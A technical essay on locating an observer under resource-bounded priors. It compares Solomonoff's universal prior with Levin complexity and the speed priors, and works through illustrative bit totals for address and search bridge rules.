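# Locating an observer with resource-bounded priors: the speed prior, Levin complexity and circuit size

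## Finding an observer inside a computed world

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in a single object, such as a string of digits, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded the field in the 1960s. Solomonoff used the idea to build a general method of prediction that treats every program that fits the data so far as a hypothesis and gives more weight to shorter ones. A few writers have since applied the method to anthropics, the study of how observers should reason about their own place in the world. In this application, the data are an observer's experiences, and the program that produces them divides naturally into a world program, which computes a world's history, and a bridge rule, which finds the observer in that history and outputs what the observer experiences.

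The usual measure penalizes such a program only for its length. A measure can also penalize its running time, or the size of a circuit that computes the same function. A bridge rule that had a small penalty may then have a large one, which shifts weight from some observers to others. Almost nobody has published on bridge rules under these penalties, so many of the results have to be derived directly from the definitions.

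### Programs, complexity and the universal prior

A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can simulate any other computer, given the right program. The kind used here reads its program from an input tape one bit at a time, without going back. It computes on separate work tapes and writes its results on an output tape that it cannot revise.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the machine print x. A long string can have a short program. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a million ones, which needs only a loop that prints a one and the number 1,000,000 as the stopping point. Hutter's general bound for encoding a number n is log n + 2 log log n bits plus a constant (logarithms here are to base 2), or about 29 bits plus the constant for a million. A record of a million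 coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are shorter than n−10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of length n has a program that saves more than ten bits. These figures depend on which universal machine runs the programs, but the difference between any two machines stays below a fixed constant.

Solomonoff's universal prior, M, turns lengths into probabilities. Feed the machine fair coin flips in place of a program, and M(x) is the chance that it prints something starting with x. Since a particular program of length |p| comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, can write M as a sum over all the programs p that print x:

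M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum is at most one because its programs are prefix-free, meaning none is the beginning of another. The shortest program usually dominates the sum, so M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)).

The probability that a given digit comes next is the total weight of the programs that print the data followed by that digit, divided by the total weight of the programs that print the data. Suppose the data so far are a million ones. A 30-bit program prints ones forever, and a 50-bit program prints a million ones and then a zero, using the extra 20 bits to specify when to switch. If these were the only two programs, the odds that the next digit is a one would be 2^20 to one, or about a million to one.

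Anybody who spreads probability over infinitely many programs must give some preference to short ones, since at most 1/ε programs can have a probability of ε or more. Halving the weight with each extra bit is a further choice, which gives a program ten bits longer than another about a thousandth of the weight.

### From a world to an experience

Suppose x encodes what an observer sees. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with a small case in which Bob sees red, Sally sees blue, and both live in World 1. Whatever probability a prior over worlds gives to World 1, it leaves open the question "will I see red or blue?", because the answer depends on whether I am Bob or Sally. M can't leave this open, because it gives weight to programs whose output begins with the data. A program that prints the whole history of World 1 prints Bob's view and Sally's mixed in with everything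 else in that world, so a program must also pick out one observer's stream and print that.

Locating a person in a computed world is not enough to determine what that person experiences. A physical theory describes particles or fields, while experience consists of things like seeing red or blue, so even a perfect description of Bob's brain has to be translated into experiences. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013) calls this mismatch a type error and the rule that repairs it a bridge rule. Both terms belong to its discussion of naturalized induction, the problem of how a reasoner can treat its own computations as events in the world it reasons about.

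Bensinger's toy reasoner, Cai, receives colours in groups of four, such as cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta. Cai supposes that it is the central tile of a three-by-three grid whose tiles are black, white or grey, and that the four colours represent its southern, western, northern and eastern neighbours. Two hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen. In the first, black tiles always look cyan, white tiles yellow and grey tiles magenta, but the tiles change according to two rules, each with an exception. In the second, the tiles change according to a single rule, under which neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but the bridge from tiles to colours needs an exception, because a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black. The two hypotheses predict different colours next.

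Complexity can move between the physics and the bridge that links it to experience, so a reasoner that penalizes complexity in only one of them will go wrong. Bensinger points out that if complex bridges carry no penalty, the universe could be a single apricot, with each atom linked separately to some complex experience. If bridges must be as simple as possible, however complex the physics becomes, the reasoner will fill its model of the world with objects shaped like mental states. Penalizing the combined complexity prevents both errors, since the apricot's bridge would have to specify the experience it was meant to explain.

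*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a later formal theory of naturalized induction by Kosoy and Appel, builds the bridge into the theory itself, without a separate complexity penalty. It applies a "bridge transform" to each hypothesis, which roughly determines which computations the physical universe executes. In Solomonoff's setting, the bridge is part of the program and adds to its length.

### UDASSA and the cost of a location

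The proposal that relies most heavily on this length is UDASSA, short for the universal distribution M plus the "absolute self-selection assumption". Wei Dai originated it in mailing-list discussions in the late 1990s, and Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* is one of the few written accounts of it. Under the self-selection assumption, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an observer should reason as if picked at random from all observers. Finney applies it to observer-moments, slices of an observer's conscious life so short that nothing perceptible changes within one. Each observer-moment is a pattern of information, M gives each pattern a weight, and one should expect to be a pattern of high weight.

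Finney strongly suspects that most of the weight of observers like us comes from two-part programs, in which the first part creates a universe where observers evolve and the second selects an observer for output. A program with the experience hard-wired would have to contain all the information in that experience, which is eight million bits if the experience is a megabyte that can't be compressed. Specifying the laws of physics and the observer's location might take far fewer bits.

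The accounting is then one line:

total length = length of the world program + length of the bridge rule

Because weights are powers of two, the sum of lengths becomes a product, 2^(−world) × 2^(−bridge). Suppose the world program is 1,000 bits long. An address bridge, which gives the observer's position directly, might take 300 bits, for a total of 1,300. A search bridge, which specifies a test and scans the world for something that passes it, might reach the same observer in 100 bits, for a total of 1,100. Under M, the search then contributes 2^200 times as much weight as the address. These numbers are invented, but a shorter bridge always contributes more weight. The world's 1,000 bits cancel out, so the relative weights of observers in one world depend only on the lengths of their bridges.

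Many people find it hard to accept that this gives different weights to observers with identical experiences. Carlsmith imagines a million people called Joe in a million numbered rooms, all with the same experience, and a bridge that names a room in binary. The number 1 takes one bit and the number 1,000,000 takes twenty. Counting only those digits, Joe in room 1 has 2^19 times the weight of Joe in the last room, though the two differ only in their room numbers. Carlsmith thinks this is close to absurd as a guide to who one is, but allows that it is useful when there are infinitely many rooms. Probability can't be divided equally among infinitely many rooms, but a penalty that grows with the length of the address keeps the total finite.

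How copying affects an observer's weight also depends on the bridge. Dai gave up UDASSA for reasons set out in posts from 2007, which he later collected as *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. One reason is a thought experiment in which a scientist has uploaded somebody's mind to a computer and throws a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 copies of the mind, all running identically. Of the 100 observer-moments across the ten equally weighted outcomes, 91 are in the outcome with 0, so by this count the uploaded mind should be 91 per cent confident that the die landed on 0. A reader of the reposted argument objected that M does not give this answer, because the program must now specify which copy is the observer.

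Both calculations can be right, depending on the bridge. If the bridge is a position in space, each copy takes as many bits to locate as the original did, so 91 copies have 91 times the weight. If the bridge first finds the family of copies and then gives a number within it, each copy takes log₂ 91, or about 6.5, more bits. Each copy then has 1/91 of the original's weight, so the family's total weight is unchanged and the probability of a 0 is again one in ten. Finney's remark that "copies count" under the universal distribution is therefore reliable only when the bridge is a position in space.

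Dai's own objection was that the 91 per cent does not matter for the decision. The scientist will support the prisoner's family if the guess is correct, and guessing "not 0" helps them in nine outcomes out of ten, however many copies there are. Dai also saw no good reason to prefer one universal machine to another or to rule out worlds that no computer could generate. These objections are to using M as the measure of what exists or what to care about. The complexity of finding an observer is still well defined once somebody has chosen a machine.

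### Two assumptions under the arithmetic

Adding the world's length to the bridge's length relies on two assumptions that Carlsmith separated and named. The work tape assumption is that the shortest programs for an observer's experience simulate a world on the machine's work tape and extract the experience from it. The input tape assumption is that the program itself is also divided this way, with one stretch of the input tape coding for the world and another for the extraction. The second assumption does not follow from the first, and any comparison of bridges that holds the world's length fixed relies on it.

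The literature offers little argument for either assumption. Finney only suspects that the two-part form dominates, and Dai called a similar claim probably true. On the work tape assumption, Carlsmith worries that "write the experience out" and "simulate a world, then look" are merely the two methods that come to mind, out of every method a computer could follow. The reply that we really are observers in an external world, and that Solomonoff's method finds the truth, comes close to assuming what it should prove. Anyone who doubts that short programs contain worlds has reason to doubt that the method finds this particular truth.

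Carlsmith thinks the input tape assumption is the weaker of the two, because a program that interleaved world and bridge might be shorter than one that kept them apart. In his example, the bridge contains the instruction "use the code of the world program as the coordinates", so it needs no separate address for whoever lives at that position. If the instruction took 20 bits instead of the 300-bit address in the example above, this otherwise unremarkable person's prior weight would increase by a factor of 2^280.

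Symmetry of information, a standard theorem that Hutter lists among the properties of K, limits how much interleaving can save. Up to a constant, the shortest joint description of two objects is as long as the shortest description of one, plus the shortest description of the other given the first and its complexity. If the first object is a world and the second is a location in it, interleaving can save no more than a constant, provided that the bridge can consult the world program, as it does in Carlsmith's example. The total is therefore still the length of the world program plus the length of the bridge, but the bridge's length depends on the world it is used in.

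The theorem does not justify the work tape assumption. It concerns programs that describe both a world and a place in it, whereas M only requires a program to output the experience, and some shorter program might do that without describing either. The theorem also does not identify the shortest bridge, or explain why that bridge should pick out a person rather than a quark, which is easier to specify in the language of physics. Results about the difficulty of locating an observer therefore compare only stated bridges in a stated world, and they apply to M only to the extent that programs of that form dominate the sum.

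### Two complaints about M

Even if we grant both assumptions, nobody can calculate M. Calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs ever print x, and no general procedure can distinguish a program that prints x after a million years from one that never does. We can run all programs in parallel and add the weight of each one when it prints x. The running total then approaches M(x), but we can't tell from it how much is still missing. Hutter (2001), in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, says that the universal distribution can be approximated to any precision, but not to a precision specified in advance.

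Finney thought approximation was good enough for his purposes, but it is less reliable for comparing observers. That comparison depends on the ratio of two such totals, both still rising at unknown rates, and a short program that has not yet printed anything could reverse their order.

The other complaint is that M does not depend on running time. If the 1,000-bit world program runs for 2^399 steps, about 10^120, before it finishes, it has the same weight as if it finished in a second. If the 100-bit search bridge works through 2^300 candidates and spends 2^20 steps on each, it still has an advantage of 2^200 over the address. Under M, saving one bit always increases a program's weight, however much computation the program needs.

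Jürgen Schmidhuber's answer was the speed prior, which Filan and colleagues describe as a computable alternative to M that gives less weight to strings no program can produce efficiently. It builds on Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Penalizing running time in this way addresses both complaints. If a program's weight is 2^(−length) divided by its running time, then after t steps the programs that have not yet printed x can add at most 1/t in total, so anyone computing the sum can stop once 1/t is small enough.

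## How Levin complexity and the speed priors charge for time

A program's cost under Levin complexity, written Kt, is its length in bits plus the logarithm of the number of steps it takes. Kt(x) is the lowest cost of any program that prints x:

Kt(x) = min ( |p| + log t(p, x) )

Here p ranges over the programs that print x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to do so. Suppose programs A and B both print x. A has 20 bits and runs for 2^30 steps, about a billion. B has 30 bits and runs for 2^10 steps, about a thousand, perhaps because its ten extra bits store something that A has to compute. Adding each program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its running time gives 20 + 30 = 50 for A and 30 + 10 = 40 for B. If no other program does better, Kt(x) is 40, while K(x), which ignores running time, is 20.

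Many other formulas would also penalize slow programs. The logarithm comes from a search method that the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973.

### Levin's search and the price of a bit

Suppose we have two algorithms for a problem whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a large number, and we don't know which is faster. Hutter suggests running both at half speed and stopping when either one finds the answer, which takes at most twice as long as the faster algorithm alone. Levin search does the same with every possible program. Infinitely many programs can't have equal shares of the computer's time, so a program p of length |p| gets a fraction 2^(−|p|) of it. These shares add up to at most one because the programs are prefix-free.

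A program p that needs t steps and gets a fraction 2^(−|p|) of the search time finishes after the search has taken t × 2^|p| steps in total. The logarithm of that number is |p| + log t, the program's score under Kt. A finishes after 2^50 steps of the search, and B after 2^40. Adding one bit to a program halves its share of the time, which doubles the wait and so adds as much to the score as doubling its running time would.

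Levin's *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984) gives two reasons to think this way of counting time is more than a convention. An algorithm can list all the strings with a Kt of n in time exponential in n, and no other measure with this property is smaller than Kt by more than a constant factor. Trying candidate answers in order of increasing Kt also solves any search problem as fast as any other method, up to a constant factor. The search method's constant grows as 2 to the length of the best program, so it is about 2^300 for a 300-bit program. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) attributes the method's limited use in practice to this constant.

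These results justify the time penalty for someone who has to find a program by trying them all. They don't show that worlds with fast programs are more likely to exist, or that observers are more likely to live in them. Anyone who uses Kt to compare observers needs a separate argument for that.

Unlike K, Kt is computable. For a program that prints a string of n bits by containing the whole string, the length plus the base-2 logarithm of the running time is a total, T, equal to n plus a term that grows roughly as log n. Any program with a lower total must be shorter than T bits and finish within 2^T steps, so there are finitely many programs to try and a time limit for each.

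Kt is easy to confuse with K^t, which *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) defines alongside it. K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, for a t fixed in advance. If the limit is 2^20 steps, A is too slow and K^t(x) is 30, but if it is 2^30 steps, A finishes in time and K^t(x) is 20. Kt(x) has no fixed limit and is the lowest value of K^t(x) + log t over all t. The difference is large for whole worlds. A limit of 10^100 steps would rule out the earlier example's 1,000-bit world program, which takes 2^399 (about 10^120) steps, whereas Kt only adds 399 to the program's length, for a total of 1,399.

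Counting running time also weakens an argument that held for K. Goldberg and colleagues point out that symmetry of information, the theorem about joint descriptions, does not hold in general for time-bounded versions of K. When running time counts, we therefore cannot assume that the lowest-complexity program for a world and a place in it splits into a lowest-complexity world and a lowest-complexity bridge.

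### FAST and the 1/t postulate

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber kept Levin's method of dividing time among programs but dropped the problem to be solved. His algorithm, FAST, computes everything that any program can compute. It works in phases. In phase i, it treats every string p of up to i bits as a program, or the start of one, runs it for 2^(i−|p|) steps, where |p| is the length of p in bits, and writes down the output.

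In phase 1, the two one-bit strings get one step each. In phase 2, they get two steps each and the four two-bit strings get one. By phase 10, a one-bit string gets 512 steps and a ten-bit string gets one. Filan and colleagues count i × 2^i steps in phase i, or 24 in phase 3 and 10,240 in phase 10. Each of the later phases takes a little more than twice as long as the one before. Every phase restarts all the programs, but the waste is limited because all the earlier phases together take less time than the current one.

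A program p prints x in the first phase i that allows it at least t steps. Phase i allows 2^(i−|p|) steps, so the program prints x in phase |p| + log t, rounded up to a whole number. Before rounding, this sum is the program's score under Kt. B prints x in phase 40, and A prints it in phase 50.

Schmidhuber compares FAST with SIMPLE, an older method of running all programs at once. SIMPLE gives every second step to program 1, every second one of the remaining steps to program 2, and so on. It also runs each program at a constant fraction of full speed, but the fraction can be extremely small. If we number the programs in order of length, a 20-bit program like A has a number above a million, so SIMPLE gives it less than one step in 2^1,000,000. FAST gives it about one step in 52 million in phase 50.

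FAST is only a schedule, and a prior also needs probabilities. In *The Speed Prior* (2002), Schmidhuber criticizes M for ignoring running time. In *The New AI* (2003), he considers it plausible that any machine generating our data has limited resources. He therefore postulates that the total prior probability of everything that no method can compute within time t is at most inversely proportional to t. All the strings that take more than a million steps then together get at most about a millionth of the probability, however short their programs are.

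To turn the postulate into a prior, Schmidhuber gives each phase of FAST half the probability of the one before, since it takes about twice as long. Phase i gets 2^(−i). Within a phase, each program that prints x has a weight of 2^(−|p|), as it does under M. The result is the original speed prior, which Filan and colleagues call S_Fast:

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−i) × (the sum of 2^(−|p|) over the programs that print x in phase i)

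The outer sum runs over all phases. Anything that FAST has not printed by the end of phase k can get probability only from later phases, whose weights sum to 2^(−k).

### Why S_Fast charges twice for length

Schmidhuber also describes S_Fast with a randomized algorithm called GUESS. GUESS first tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, it sets a limit of 2^i steps. The machine then starts with an empty program. Whenever it needs the next bit of its program, GUESS tosses the coin to supply the bit and halves the limit. GUESS stops when the machine has taken more steps than the limit allows. S_Fast(x) is the probability that the output begins with x.

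To run program B, the coin must first produce the right 30 bits, which has a probability of 2^(−30). Each bit halves the budget, and the remainder must cover B's 2^10 steps, so the budget must start at 2^40 or more. This requires at least 39 tails in a row, which has a probability of 2^(−39). The chance of running B to the end is therefore 2^(−69). For program A, the coin must produce 20 bits, with a probability of 2^(−20), and the budget must start at 2^50 or more, with a probability of 2^(−49). The product is again 2^(−69), so the two programs are equally likely to run to the end, although A runs for about a million times as long.

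Every bit of a program is paid for twice in this game, once because the coin has to match it and once because it halves the budget. Proposition 3 of Filan and colleagues makes the double charge explicit. A program first prints x in some phase i, where it adds 2^(−i) × 2^(−|p|) to the sum. It prints x again in every later phase and adds half as much each time, so in total it adds twice the first amount. Because i is |p| + log t rounded up, 2^(−i) is between one half and the whole of 2^(−|p|)/t. Multiplying by 2 × 2^(−|p|) gives a contribution between one and two times 2^(−2|p|)/t. Up to a constant factor, then,

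S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x)

where the sum is over all programs that print x. Filan and colleagues' own speed prior charges for length only once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)

Each term in S_Kt is 2^(−c), where c is the program's cost under Kt. Filan and colleagues show that S_Kt is also equal, again up to a constant factor, to the sum over FAST's phases of 2^(−i) times the number of programs that print x in phase i. This sum already favors short programs, because FAST gives them more steps in each phase. S_Fast favors them further by weighting the programs within each phase by length. Hutter wrote in 2007 that the speed prior is to Kt what M is to K. This fits S_Kt, which Filan, Leike and Hutter introduced later, better than it fits Schmidhuber's original.

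The costs of the two programs in bits are:

| Prior | Cost of a program | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | length | 20 | 30 |
| S_Kt | length + log time | 50 | 40 |
| S_Fast | 2 × length + log time | 70 | 70 |

A has 1,024 times B's weight under M, B has 1,024 times A's weight under S_Kt, and the two have equal weights under S_Fast. More generally, a program that is b bits shorter than a rival can take up to 2^b times as long under S_Kt before its weight drops below the rival's, and up to 4^b times as long under S_Fast. Despite its name, S_Fast gives short, slow programs more relative weight than S_Kt does. Filan and colleagues proved stronger results about prediction for S_Kt, but S_Fast takes less time to compute.

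Both priors satisfy the 1/t postulate. For S_Kt, this follows from the same 1/t bound on slow programs that makes the prior computable.

The idea of a machine with limited resources does not determine this exact penalty, however. In GUESS, a budget of 2^i steps has probability 2^(−i), so each budget adds one step to the average. Since there are infinitely many budgets, the average is infinite, and Schmidhuber notes that the expected running time is unbounded too. A slightly steeper penalty, such as 1/t^1.01, would make the average budget finite, which somebody with limited resources might well prefer. Penalties of 1/t² or 1/√t would also favour fast programs, but each would equate an extra bit of program length with a different increase in running time. The choice of penalty can therefore decide whether a short, slow program gets more weight than a longer, faster one.

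### What happens to slow programs in the long run

The speed priors are named for a theorem about infinite sequences. Suppose that some program prints the first n digits of a sequence within f(n) steps, for every n. Let g(n) grow strictly faster than f(n), so that f(n)/g(n) approaches zero. Then, as n grows, the total weight of the programs that need at least g(n) steps, divided by the total weight of those that need at most f(n), also approaches zero. Schmidhuber proved this for S_Fast. Filan and colleagues proved it for S_Kt and know of no other priors that have this property and also satisfy the 1/t postulate.

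The proof for S_Kt compares two bounds. The slow programs together weigh at most 1/g(n), because their running times are at least g(n) and their terms 2^(−|p|) add up to at most one. The known program, which we can call q, weighs at least 2^(−|q|)/f(n) by itself. The slow programs' weight, divided by the fast programs' weight, is then at most

2^|q| × f(n)/g(n)

The length of q is fixed, so this bound approaches zero.

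The sequence may have to be very long before the bound is small. If q has 100 bits and needs n steps, and the slow programs need n² steps, the bound is 2^100/n, which stays above one until the sequence has more than 2^100 digits, or about 10^30. An observer's experience is much shorter. If it is a megabyte long, n is about 2^23, and a program that takes n² steps is charged only 23 bits more for time than one that takes n steps. The slower program still has more weight under S_Kt if it is 24 bits shorter, and under S_Fast if it is only 12 bits shorter. For finite experiences, which program has more weight depends on the total charges for length and time in each case, and the theorem alone does not determine this.

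A constant-factor speed-up has no such effect, even in the long run. If one program always takes 1,000 times as long as another, its time term is about ten bits larger, whether it prints a hundred digits or a trillion. If it is also 20 bits shorter, it keeps about a thousand times the faster program's weight under S_Kt. Rewriting a program to run ten times as fast, without making it longer, lowers its total for length and time by only 3.3 bits.

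Based on the theorem, Schmidhuber recommends predicting the continuation that gives the whole string the lowest Kt. FAST prints any sequence as quickly as the fastest program for that sequence does, up to a constant factor, and it reaches the first n digits, x, after on the order of 2^Kt(x) steps. In the limit, then, only continuations that a program can compute within a time of that order have any probability. Schmidhuber applies the rule to the future of the universe.

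### Logical depth

Charles Bennett's logical depth also combines program length with running time, but it measures something different from Kt. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett weights programs by length alone and asks how long the programs with most of the weight take to run. A string is t steps deep, with b bits of confidence, if the programs that print it within t steps have less than 2^(−b) of the total weight of all programs that print it. If A and B are the only programs that print x, B has slightly less than 2^(−10) of the weight. A, which runs for 2^30 steps, has the rest, so x is nearly 2^30 steps deep with ten bits of confidence.

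A string can have a high Kt and still be shallow. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a Kt of about a million or more, but a program that contains the record prints it quickly. A million ones have a low Kt and are shallow too, because a short program prints them quickly. Bennett's candidate for a deep string is the second million digits of pi. They look random, but a short program can compute pi and discard the first million digits. Nobody had proved that they are deep, because a short, fast program for them might exist.

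In *Computational Depth*, Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues give a version of Bennett's definition that is easier to compare with Kt. They define the depth of x at significance level s as the shortest running time of any program that prints x and is less than s bits longer than the shortest program that prints x. At s = 5, only A is short enough, so the depth is 2^30. At s = 11, B qualifies too, and the depth falls to 2^10. Depth therefore depends on how much extra length we allow, while Kt adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time.

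The definitions also put a limit on how much a time charge can matter. If x has depth t at significance level s, some program less than s bits longer than the shortest prints x in t steps, so

Kt(x) < K(x) + s + log t

The two measures are close for a shallow string, and can be far apart only if every program of nearly minimal length for the string is slow. Bennett regards a fossil as deep because it is plausible only as the product of a long evolution. If an evolved observer's memories are deep for the same reason, they are among the strings for which penalizing running time can make the most difference.

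## Giving an address or running a search: what a time charge changes

A program that outputs a deep experience has to run for a long time, whether to compute the world, to find the observer in it, or both. In the earlier example, both bridge rules read from the 1,000-bit world that takes 2^399 steps to compute. The address bridge adds 300 bits and hardly any time, while the search bridge adds 100 bits and up to 2^320 steps (2^20 for each of 2^300 candidates). M favors the search bridge, since the total program length is 1,100 bits with the search and 1,300 with the address. No published work seems to have repeated the comparison under Kt, but it can be done directly from the definition of Kt.

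Only the figure for the world's running time comes from a source. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd estimates that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations, or roughly 2^399. A theorem of quantum mechanics limits how many operations per second a system with a given energy can perform, and Lloyd applies it to all the matter within the cosmic horizon over the age of the universe. The other figures are illustrative, although 2^300 happens to be close to his estimate of how many bits that matter can register, about 10^90, so a 300-bit address could pick out any one of those bits.

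Lloyd interprets the 10^120 operations as both the most that the universe's matter can have computed and the fewest that a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe. An ordinary computer might need far more steps to simulate quantum physics, so using 2^399 as its running time is an assumption. This assumption has little effect on the comparison when both bridges need the whole world simulated. If the simulation took a thousand times as long, each total would rise by about ten bits and the gap between them would stay the same.

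### One charge for the whole run

Kt counts every step a program takes, whether the step computes the world or looks for the observer. Under this joint charging, the totals are:

address: 1,000 + 300 + log(2^399 + 2^9) ≈ 1,699

search: 1,000 + 100 + log(2^399 + 2^320) ≈ 1,499

The 2^9 steps are for reading the address. The search takes about 10^96 steps, but running the world takes 2^79 times as long, so the search time adds less than 10^(−23) of a bit to the total, and the search keeps its full 200-bit advantage over the address.

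If the world takes W steps and the bridge takes B, the bridge's time adds log(1 + B/W) bits. This is almost nothing when B is much smaller than W, one bit when they are equal, and about k bits when the bridge takes 2^k times as long as the world. Charging for both parts together is therefore the same, to within one bit, as charging for the slower part alone.

A bridge that reads through a world once can't be much slower than the world. A computer writes at most one symbol per step, so a history of 2^399 steps contains at most 2^399 written symbols. Testing each symbol for 2^20 steps would take 2^419 steps and add only 20 bits. A search could take longer if its candidates were combinations of symbols scattered across the history, but then an address would have to be longer too. With 2^n candidates, where n is well above 400, the search would require n + 1,120 bits and the address n + 1,399.

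If every bridge needs the whole world, joint charging shifts weight between worlds but hardly at all between observers in the same world. When one world takes a billion times as long to compute as another, every observer in the slower world gets the same extra penalty of about 30 bits.

A bridge can also combine a search with a short address. The forum post *Boltzmann Brains and Within-model vs. Between-models Probability* raises the worry that part of the description length needed to locate ourselves grows as the logarithm of the number of stars, although Occam's razor is not supposed to penalize a theory for containing many stars. A commenter replied that finding observers might be simple, in which case a program need only contain the instruction "find observer #2345671 in universe #3". The observer's number has 22 binary digits, so with a 100-bit test the bridge is a little over 122 bits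 long, still far below 300. Its length grows with the number of observers, and empty stars add nothing to it. Under Kt, empty stars still add to the world's running time, but doubling that time adds one bit.

The post *a computational complexity argument for many worlds* proposes a close relative of joint charging. It weights universes by how many observer-moments they produce per unit of computing time, as if many universes ran in parallel, the short ones restarted whenever they finished, and observer-moments were picked at random from the results. As under Kt, the computing time is that of the whole universe, but there is no penalty for locating an observer. Suppose a world of W steps contains N observers, each with an address of log N bits. Leaving out the length of the world program, each observer has a weight of 1/(N × W) under S_Kt, so all N together have 1/W, compared with N/W under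 the post's measure. The post's author objects to speed priors without the factor N because they penalize a large universe for its computation and give it no credit for its additional observers. This objection also applies to S_Kt whenever the bridges are addresses of this kind.

### A separate charge for the bridge

Under joint charging, a slow bridge adds little to the time charge if the world program is even slower. Someone who thinks of the world and the observer as two successive choices might prefer to charge separately for the program that computes the world and for the bridge, which takes the finished history as input. The time charge is then log W + log B. This measure differs from Kt, and the case for it depends on treating the history as already available when the bridge starts.

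On a random-access machine, which can go straight to any numbered place in its memory, 2^9 (or 512) steps are enough to read a 300-bit address and fetch what is there. (A machine that has to travel along a tape gives a different result.) The totals are now:

address: 1,000 + 300 + 399 + 9 = 1,708

search: 1,000 + 100 + 399 + 320 = 1,819

Giving the address takes 111 fewer bits than running the search, however many candidates there are. Naming one of 2^n candidates takes n bits, and testing all of them takes at least 2^n steps, for which the time charge is also n bits, so an exhaustive search only replaces the bits of the address with as many bits of time. The difference comes from the test, which takes 100 bits to describe and 20 for its running time, less the nine bits of time for reading the address.

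Under separate charging, a search can have a lower total than an address only if the world's structure lets it skip most of the candidates. Suppose each test rules out half of those that remain, as a traveller might pick the right galaxy, then the right star, then the right planet. Three hundred tests would then be enough, and they would take about 2^28 steps. The total would be 1,527 bits if the instructions still fit into 100 bits.

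### Computing only part of the world

An address can also shorten the computation of the world itself. If influences travel at a limited speed, what happens at a given place depends only on earlier events close enough to have affected it. A program that starts with the address can compute only those events, while a program that has to search must compute each place before it can test it.

Suppose the events that lead to the observer take only 2^150 steps to compute. Under ordinary joint charging, the total for the address is then 1,300 + 150 = 1,450 bits, which is less than the 1,499 bits for the search. If the search computed each candidate's past separately instead of computing the whole world once, its total would rise to 1,550 bits, because 2^300 candidates would take 2^450 steps.

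The address is 200 bits longer than the search, so it is preferred only if the shortcut makes the world more than 2^200 times faster to compute. For an observer like us, leaving out irrelevant events would save far less. Lloyd counts only the matter within the particle horizon, the region from which we could have received information by now. Much of what has happened there is too recent and too distant to have reached us. If matter has dominated the universe for most of its history, as Lloyd assumes, about a twentieth of the operations could have affected us, so leaving out the rest saves only about four bits. The shortcut saves more if the world program computes a universe far larger than its visible part.

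A program could save more time by simplifying events that do affect the observer, but too slightly to notice. A commenter on the forum post *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?* suspects that a speed prior would favour a program that computes your brain in fine detail and only approximates everything else in the universe. Under Kt, the whole time charge on the world is 399 bits, so instructions for an approximation that add more than 399 bits to the program can never lower its total Kt, however much time they save. It is unknown whether a shorter set of instructions could reproduce a person's whole experience.

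### Doubling the price of length

S_Fast counts each bit of length twice and running time once, which helps whichever bridge is shorter. Here are all the totals in bits:

| Measure | Address | Search |
|---|---|---|
| M | 1,300 | 1,100 |
| Kt, joint charging | 1,699 | 1,499 |
| Kt, separate charging | 1,708 | 1,819 |
| Kt, joint charging, address computes 2^150 steps | 1,450 | 1,499 |
| S_Fast, joint charging | 2,999 | 2,599 |
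| S_Fast, separate charging | 3,008 | 2,919 |
| S_Fast, joint charging, address computes 2^150 steps | 2,750 | 2,599 |

Under joint charging, the search's lead grows from 200 bits to 400. The two results that favored the address under Kt now favor the search. With separate charging, the 300 bits of address count as 600, while testing 2^300 candidates still adds only 300 bits for time, so an exhaustive search can win. In the other case, the address wins only if the shortcut makes the world 2^400 times faster, which is impossible when the world takes only 2^399 steps.

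These reversals result solely from the penalty on length. Whether a time charge favours addresses or searches therefore depends on the choice of speed prior and on whether the bridge's time counts separately.

### Searching every possible world

A program can also search beyond one world by running every possible program in turn, as FAST does, and applying the test to everything they produce. If the instructions for running all programs take 50 bits, adding the 100-bit search gives a total of only 150 bits under M, because the 1,000-bit description of the world is no longer needed. The search would take an enormous number of steps, but the number of steps does not affect the total under M.

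The weak point of the search is its test, which must now reject everything else that any program produces, including strings that merely resemble the observer. A test that works within one world may accept the wrong thing when it has to cover all of them. Hutter (2009) makes a similar point about predictions in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*. A theory that includes every computable universe includes ours, but we can't use it to predict anything until we know which universe we are in. Knowing that is equivalent to knowing the program that generates our universe, so the larger theory gains us little.

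Even if the 100-bit test is good enough, Kt removes the saving. FAST reaches the end of our world program in phase 1,399, since the program has 1,000 bits and takes 2^399 steps. Filan and colleagues give the total number of steps in the first k phases as 2^(k+1) × (k − 1) + 2, which for k = 1,399 is about 2^1,410. The search through all programs therefore comes to 150 + 1,410 = 1,560 bits before it has tested anything, and up to about 20 more if it tests every symbol as it appears. The total for running the right world directly is lower, at 1,499 bits, because dropping the 1,000-bit description adds 1,011 bits of time.

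The same thing happens with any other world. FAST takes at least 2^k steps to finish a program whose Kt cost is k. A program that finds a world by running FAST must therefore have a higher Kt cost than the world program it finds, because its running time alone contributes at least k and the length of its own instructions adds to that.

Counting is an even simpler way to produce every world. Hutter imagines writing the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on in one endless string. The string contains a complete description of our universe, but if we read that description as a number u, it is the u-th number in the list, so its address is the description itself.

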